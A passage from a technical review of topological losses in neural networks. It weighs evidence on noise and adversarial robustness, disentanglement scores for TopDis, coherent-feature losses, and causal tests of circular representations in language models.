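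The best way to test robustness to a shift between data sources would be to train on one source, choose all settings without using the new source, and then compare how far accuracy falls on the new source with and without the loss. If the loss raises accuracy equally on both sources, it has improved the model in general without reducing that fall.

### Noise resistance without homology

Direct evidence that topological losses improve robustness is scarcest for random corruption. Truong and Hasson's topographic networks are a useful comparison because they use a structural loss without persistent homology. Truong and Hasson compared a weight-similarity loss with an activation-similarity loss. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks at each of six strengths of each loss, plus ten ordinary networks.

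They first added random noise to the weights of the final layer. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 per cent with the weight-similarity loss and by 10 to 20 per cent with the activation-similarity loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell on average twice as much with activation similarity as with weight similarity. Weight similarity also did better than ordinary training on both datasets. If the noise wasn't proportional to the size of the weights, part of this advantage could come from larger weights, which the same noise affects less.

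They then added three kinds of noise to the test images: independent noise in each pixel, smoother noise with more power at low frequencies, and random black and white pixels. Weight similarity generally did better than activation similarity on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 only at high noise levels. It compared less favourably with ordinary networks, whose scores it approached or exceeded at the strongest setting of the loss. The scores were relative to each network's accuracy on clean images, which fell by up to 3 per cent under moderate settings, so a better score doesn't always mean more correct answers.

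Another structural loss improved resistance to adversarial attacks. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) trained networks so that the similarities between their representations of different images matched similarities derived from brain recordings. The smallest change to an image that caused an error rose from a median of 0.0025 to 0.0034, measured by the largest change to any pixel. This loss doesn't use persistent homology either. If a topological loss produces a gain of similar size, the gain may come from constraining representations in general rather than from topology.

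### Isolating the effect of topology

Comparing networks trained with and without the topological loss is necessary, but it can't show that topology caused any difference in robustness, because a loss on spanning-tree edges also changes the scale of the representations, the spread of each class and the network's sensitivity to its inputs. The following controls would help separate these effects.

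| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The same network and batches with $\lambda = 0$, and equal effort spent on tuning | The batches or the tuning caused the gain |
| The same penalty on randomly chosen pairs instead of tree edges | Controlling any set of distances is enough |
| A variance penalty that makes the classes equally compact | Compactness matters, not connectivity |
| A direct penalty on sensitivity, matched to the topological network's average input gradient | The loss only makes the network smoother |

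The second control is particularly easy to add. For a batch of 100, the program would choose 99 random pairs at each step instead of the 99 tree edges. Random pairs are usually farther apart, so the target distance would need adjusting to keep the overall scale the same. If the network became just as robust, choosing the edges by persistent homology would be unnecessary.

A test of adversarial robustness must give the attack access to everything the model uses at test time. If the topological loss acts only during training, the result is an ordinary network, and a standard white-box attack can use its gradients directly. An attack on a model with a topological filter or layer must also go through that component. The test also needs several attacks and random starting points, since a weak attack can make any defence look good.

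Measurements of smoothness can't replace these tests. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the loss of two adversarially trained networks over 20 steps of PGD. The loss curves were nearly identical, with average final losses only 0.052 apart, but the networks differed markedly in robustness under strong attack.

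## Do topological losses make representations more interpretable?

Calling a representation interpretable can mean that a plot of it shows the true arrangement of the data, that each latent coordinate tracks one factor such as size or colour, or that the network's internal features explain how it produces its output. None of these properties implies the others. A plot can show ten clusters correctly even though its axes don't correspond to any factor, and a hidden layer can contain a perfect ring that later layers don't use.

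### Plots that show the data's arrangement

When Moor and colleagues claim that preserving topology "can improve interpretability", they mean plots of the latent codes. Their best evidence is their plot of the SPHERES dataset, which shows the nested structure they already knew the data had. Someone plotting unfamiliar data can't check the plot this way and could be misled. Vandaele and colleagues, for example, produced a prominent ring from cell data with a branching structure just by raising the weight of a loop loss.

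Quality scores don't settle whether topological losses make representations more interpretable, because different scores measure different properties. Suppose the data form a ring of 100 points. One plot cuts the ring and straightens it into a row, which keeps 99 of the 100 neighbouring pairs together but loses the loop. Another plot draws a perfect ring with the points in random order, so the persistence diagram is exactly right but only about 2 of the 100 pairs remain neighbours. The row scores higher on preserving nearest neighbours, and the shuffled ring scores higher on matching the persistence diagram. The row is far more useful for finding similar inputs, though only the ring correctly suggests a cycle.

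A direct test would be to show people plots from several methods, without naming the methods, and ask questions with known answers, such as how many groups there are, which group surrounds which, or whether the data form a cycle. Moor, Vandaele, Clémot and their colleagues don't report such a test. They rely on numerical scores, simple models that predict labels from the plotted positions, and their own reading of the plots.

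### One coordinate for each factor

A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor that varies in the data. In pictures of a moving object, for example, one coordinate might control the object's horizontal position and another its size. *Disentanglement Learning via Topology* (Balabin, Voronkova and colleagues, 2023) introduced TopDis, a topological loss for learning such representations, and added it to variational autoencoders.

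If a coordinate controls only horizontal position, raising it slides the object in every picture sideways. Pictures that looked alike still look alike, so the batch keeps its clusters and loops. If the coordinate also changes the shape of some objects, some pictures become more similar and others less so. RTD can detect this because each original picture is paired with the one produced by raising the coordinate.

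1. The encoder maps a batch of images to latent codes.
2. The program picks one latent coordinate at random and shifts it, leaving the others alone.
3. The decoder turns both the original and the shifted codes into images.
4. The program computes RTD between the two sets of images and adds it, with a weight, to the ordinary loss.

The shift isn't the same distance for every code. If F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with the batch's mean and variance, the new value is

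$$z' = F^{-1}\big(F(z) + C\big).$$

For a standard normal distribution and C = 1/8, a code at 0 moves to 0.32 and a code at 1 moves to 1.83. The program leaves out codes above 1.15, because the sum would exceed 1. The shift preserves the normal distribution wherever it applies, so the decoder mostly receives codes like those it has learned to handle.

The topological loss can conflict with accurate reconstruction. When the gradients of the topological and reconstruction losses point in partly opposite directions, Balabin and colleagues remove the part of the topological gradient that opposes the reconstruction gradient. For example, if the reconstruction gradient is (1, 0) and the topological gradient is (−1, 2), the topological gradient becomes (0, 2).

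The theoretical argument for TopDis is that a genuine factor acts on the data by a continuous and reversible transformation, which preserves topology. But transformations that mix factors can preserve it too. For example, a dataset might contain pictures of a small white disc on a large canvas, with the disc's horizontal and vertical positions varying independently with the same normal distribution. The distance between two pictures depends only on how far apart the discs are. If we rotate both latent axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate moves the disc diagonally, mixing the two factors. But the rotation doesn't change the distribution or the distances, so the expected TopDis loss stays the same.

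This ambiguity is behind a well-known 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues, that a purely statistical method can't guarantee disentanglement without labels. Balabin and colleagues reply that the result doesn't apply to TopDis, because TopDis shifts the coordinates and uses the topology of the data. The disc example suggests that the ambiguity can remain even when a method does both. But real data are rarely as symmetric as the disc, and the variational autoencoder may itself favour certain axes.

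The definition of disentanglement behind TopDis is also a poor fit for cyclic factors such as hue and orientation, because it gives each factor a single real-valued coordinate. The encoder has to cut the circle of values somewhere to fit it onto that coordinate.

### Disentanglement scores

*Disentanglement Learning via Topology* tests TopDis with five kinds of variational autoencoder on four datasets with known factors. Three of the datasets contain computer-generated images, and the fourth, MPI 3D, contains images of physical objects on a robotic platform. The table gives the DCI disentanglement score without and with TopDis. This score approaches 1 when each latent coordinate helps to predict only one factor.

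| Baseline | dSprites | 3D Shapes | 3D Faces | MPI 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.440 → 0.506 | 0.913 → 0.998 | 0.873 → 0.854 | 0.238 → 0.337 |
| FactorVAE | 0.534 → 0.521 | 0.848 → 0.940 | 0.848 → 0.867 | 0.391 → 0.438 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.543 → 0.556 | 0.877 → 0.901 | 0.822 → 0.859 | 0.233 → 0.356 |
| ControlVAE | 0.557 → 0.578 | 0.633 → 0.795 | 0.713 → 0.760 | 0.178 → 0.274 |
| DAVA | 0.395 → 0.551 | 0.762 → 0.836 | 0.822 → 0.814 | 0.268 → 0.401 |

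The score rises in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The mutual information gap, which measures how much more information about a factor the best coordinate contains than the second best, also rises on average, from 0.30 to 0.35 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.31 on MPI 3D. Across all four measures in the study, TopDis does better in 70 of 80 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 5. Balabin and colleagues report a success rate of 94 per cent, which includes the ties.

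This is fairly strong evidence that the loss helps, since it improves several different baselines. Some gains are small, though. The β-VAE's gain of 0.066 on dSprites is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.102. The best score on MPI 3D is only 0.438, so the coordinates still mix factors considerably on images of real objects. Adding TopDis changes reconstruction error little on most datasets, but raises it by about 10 per cent for a plain variational autoencoder on dSprites.

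These scores require labelled factors, which most real data lack. Balabin and colleagues also searched for useful directions in StyleGAN, a network that generates photographs of faces, by minimising RTD after a shift. They found directions for head angle, smiling and hair colour, but people had to look at the faces to identify what each direction changed.

Other researchers have used topology only to measure disentanglement. *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models through Manifold Topology* (2020) introduces a score that is computed using only the decoder and is based on the topology of the generated data with respect to each latent dimension. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* reports that this score ranked models similarly to established measures. However, a useful measure is not necessarily a useful training objective, and the survey calls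 the work on topological disentanglement losses preliminary.

### Language and vision models

Most research on topology in language models and vision transformers measures the topology of their representations without training for it. *TIPS* (2026) computes the components and loops formed by the tokens of a question at a chosen layer of a language model. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) tracks the topology of a small vision transformer over 100 epochs of training on ImageNet-100, measuring its layers on a fixed set of 1,000 images.

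Such measurements can show where to look for an explanation. When Malhotra and colleagues averaged the activations of a prompt's last 16 tokens instead of only the last one, the differences between training objectives became much weaker. The distinguishing structure therefore lies mainly at the last token, where the model begins its answer. But this finding doesn't identify what the structure represents or how the model uses it.

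Interventions are rare. Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, write that they know of no earlier work that used 0-dimensional persistent homology as a training signal for aligning language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations. Each prompt in a batch contributes one point, the average of its last-layer activations. Each reference answer contributes another, the average of its input embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The program finds the minimum spanning tree of all these points and keeps the edges that join a prompt to an answer, called bridges. For a bridge from prompt p to answer a, the loss is

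$$1 - \cos\big(z_a - z_p,\; h_p - z_p\big),$$

where $z_p$ and $z_a$ are the two points and $h_p$ is the average last-layer activation over the answer to p. Minimising the loss turns the model's movement from prompt to answer towards the direction of the bridge.

The bridge may lead to the answer to a different prompt. The two kinds of points also come from opposite ends of the network, so they may form two distant clusters. If the gap between the clusters is larger than every merging distance inside them, the tree contains exactly one bridge, so the loss acts on only one prompt in the batch.

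The fine-tuned model's score from a reward model, which predicts human preferences, rose from 64.2 to 67.8, and its accuracy at following instructions rose from 68.5 to 71.8 per cent. Pan and colleagues also report that bridges worked better than random pairs, nearest neighbours or each prompt's own answer, which suggests that the choice of edges matters. They had also hoped for more interpretable behaviour, but these scores measure the quality of the answers, not whether the answers are easier to explain.

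*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) applies a topological loss to soft prompts, which are trained vectors that replace written instructions in a language model's input. One part of the loss controls the distance from each vector to its near neighbours, and another preserves loops by attraction and repulsion. The design is based on a correlation between the lifetimes of topological features and the model's accuracy, so this loss is also meant to improve performance.

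Sparse autoencoders would be a natural place to test interpretability. They rewrite a network's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active for any input, and researchers try to work out what each feature responds to. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains matched pairs of sparse autoencoders on three frozen vision models, with and without a sparsity penalty, and compares how consistently their features respond to a single concept. The same design would suit a topological penalty, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

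### Features that respond to neighbouring inputs

The most relevant results for individual features come from a loss that has a topological motivation but doesn't compute persistent homology. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) wanted each feature to be active on inputs that lie close together. They took the idea from neuroscience, where, for example, each head direction cell responds to a continuous range of directions.

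Their loss, COH, starts from a matrix of non-negative activations with one row per input and one column per feature. If $r_i$ is the row of input i, and $v_i$ is the squared activation of a feature on that input divided by the sum of its squared activations, the feature's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_i v_i \,\|r_i - \mu\|^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_i v_i\, r_i.$$

Suppose four inputs have representations 0, 1, 3 and 7. A feature that is equally active on the inputs at 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, while one equally active on those at 0 and 7 has a variance of 12.25. Both features are equally sparse, so a sparsity penalty penalises them equally, but COH strongly favours the feature with neighbouring inputs. COH also applies the same requirement with inputs and features swapped. Further terms ensure that every input has a feature that describes it well and that every feature is needed to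 describe some input.

Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if all these quantities are at most $\varepsilon$, and the maps between inputs and features don't stretch distances, the inputs and features have similar persistence diagrams. If thresholds are measured as full distances, their proof bounds the shift in births and deaths by $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the mean pairwise distance. In a test on two circles, $\varepsilon$ was 0.14, so the shift could reach 0.75 in units of the mean distance, enough to remove any loop with a persistence below 1.5. Even a single perfect circle has a persistence of only about 1.36, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the features will form loops, although they did in the experiment.

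That experiment also shows that a good plot of the inputs doesn't guarantee interpretable features. A plain autoencoder, a sparse one and one with COH all arranged the inputs in much the same way, but the features also formed two circles only in the one with COH.

The next test used images of the digit 6 at 72 angles. For each feature, the researchers computed a tuning score, which is 1 if the feature responds to a single angle and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. They called a feature tuned if it scored above 0.5.

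| Autoencoder | Tuned features | Mean tuning score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.8% | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Sparse | 63.3% | 0.58 | 0.010 |
| With COH | 100% | 0.88 | 0.011 |

The cutoff is lenient, since a feature that responds equally over a 217-degree arc would just reach it. The mean scores are more informative. A score of 0.88 corresponds to an equal response over an arc of about 100 degrees, and 0.58 to one over about 196 degrees.

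With two digits, 3 and 7, the results depended on the random starting weights. Some runs kept the digits apart, while others merged them into a single circle that encoded the angle but not which digit it was. Both arrangements satisfied the loss equally well. With an added sparsity penalty, training produced the arrangement with separate digits.

Gaukstad and colleagues also trained a small BERT language model with COH on its token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ten words that most activated each feature and asked whether all ten shared a category. By this test, an average of 87.6 of the 256 features were interpretable, compared with none when the embeddings were non-negative but trained without the COH loss. The interpretable features included ones for years, kinship terms and place names.

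The difference is too large to dismiss, but the judge was another language model, and human readers might judge differently. The language experiment also lacked a comparison with a sparsity penalty. Most importantly, a list of words shows what activates a feature but not how later layers use it, so two features with equally coherent lists could have very different effects on the output.

### What a known shape can and cannot explain

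The best argument for topological losses is that they let a designer who knows the shape of the data give a coordinate a meaning. If the data follow a cycle and the codes go round a ring in the right order, the angle on the ring indicates the stage of the cycle. In the gust autoencoder of Smith and colleagues, the angle indicated the stage of the wing's encounter with the gust. If the data contain five known types and the codes form five matching clusters, a code's cluster indicates its type.

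However, the ring alone doesn't ensure that the angle is accurate. Carrière and colleagues note that Betti numbers stay the same when one shape deforms smoothly into another. Suppose an encoder places an object with true angle $\theta$ on a circle at

$$\varphi = \theta + 0.9 \sin\theta.$$

The codes still cover the whole circle in the right order, so the loop remains. But a turn of one degree moves the code by 1.9 degrees near $\theta = 0$ and by only 0.1 degrees near $\theta = 180°$. Reading the angle directly from the ring would give errors of up to 52 degrees. For densely sampled data, a persistence diagram would barely change, even though it depends on distances, because the codes still fill the same circle.

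A persistence diagram also doesn't show what a loop represents. Weekdays, hues or the orientation of an object could all produce the same diagram, and we can tell them apart only by looking at the inputs.

Even if the loop is accurate and its meaning is known, it may have no effect on the network's output. A topological loss on a hidden layer depends on the layer's activations, not on the weights that carry them forward. Suppose the loss acts on two units whose activations form a perfect ring, and all their outgoing weights are zero. The loss is as low as it can be, but the ring doesn't affect the output.

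A language model can represent weekdays in a circle and still fail at calculating with them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months that arose in ordinary training, without a topological loss. It also studies questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 has the circular representations, but its accuracy on these questions is trivial.

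A capable model can also answer such questions without rotating round the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Copying the internal representation of 6 + 8 from an addition problem into a question about months often made the model answer February. Copying in the other direction, from questions about months into addition problems, produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases.

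The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the input month at the month's token, but they couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. So the circles are real, but someone who saw only their shape would have guessed the wrong algorithm.

### Moving a representation along the loop

A causal test can show whether a network uses a loop. Suppose a network estimates the angle of an object, and a topological loss has shaped one of its hidden layers into a ring. Researchers first fit a closed curve $\sigma$ through the average activations at each known angle. They then take an input with angle $\theta$ and activation h, and replace the activation with

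$$h' = h + \sigma(\theta + \Delta) - \sigma(\theta).$$

The remaining layers run as usual. For an object at 40 degrees and $\Delta = 30°$, the network should now output 70 degrees, while its output for the object's identity should stay the same. Steps of the same length in random directions serve as a control, because any disturbance may change the network's output.

| Effect on the output | Likely explanation |
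|---|---|
| It changes by the predicted angle | The later layers use the position on the loop |
| It hardly changes | The later layers ignore the loop |
| It changes in sudden jumps | The loop connects separate states |
| It changes as much after random steps | The network is sensitive to disturbance in general |

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between two days on the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B represent the time of day, as earlier work had suggested. Mentioning an early or late hour shifted a weekday's representation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

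The intervention, which gave clearer evidence, used sentences cut off just before the hour was stated, such as one about when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the representation of the weekday up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not by position on the circle.

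Moving along the circle does change the day, but how smoothly depends on the layer. After an intervention at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. At layer 28, the change was smoother. Gupta and colleagues explain that activations this close to the output translate almost directly into word probabilities, so a smooth response there reveals little about the earlier computation. A causal test of an imposed loop should therefore intervene early enough for later layers to process the change. Weekdays are also discrete, and a continuous factor such as the angle of an object might give a smoother response.

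An autoencoder's decoder is an easier case because the latent code is its only input. Moving the code along a ring will usually change the image, so the test is whether the image changes as predicted. In a hidden layer of a classifier or language model, information can also reach the output through dimensions outside the loop, so moving the activation along the loop may have no effect on the output.

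Researchers could test whether the topological loss contributed anything by repeating the intervention on a network trained without it, using a curve fitted in the same way. If both networks respond equally well, the loss has made the ring tidier without making the network depend more on the ring. No published study seems to have run this comparison for a loop imposed by a topological loss.
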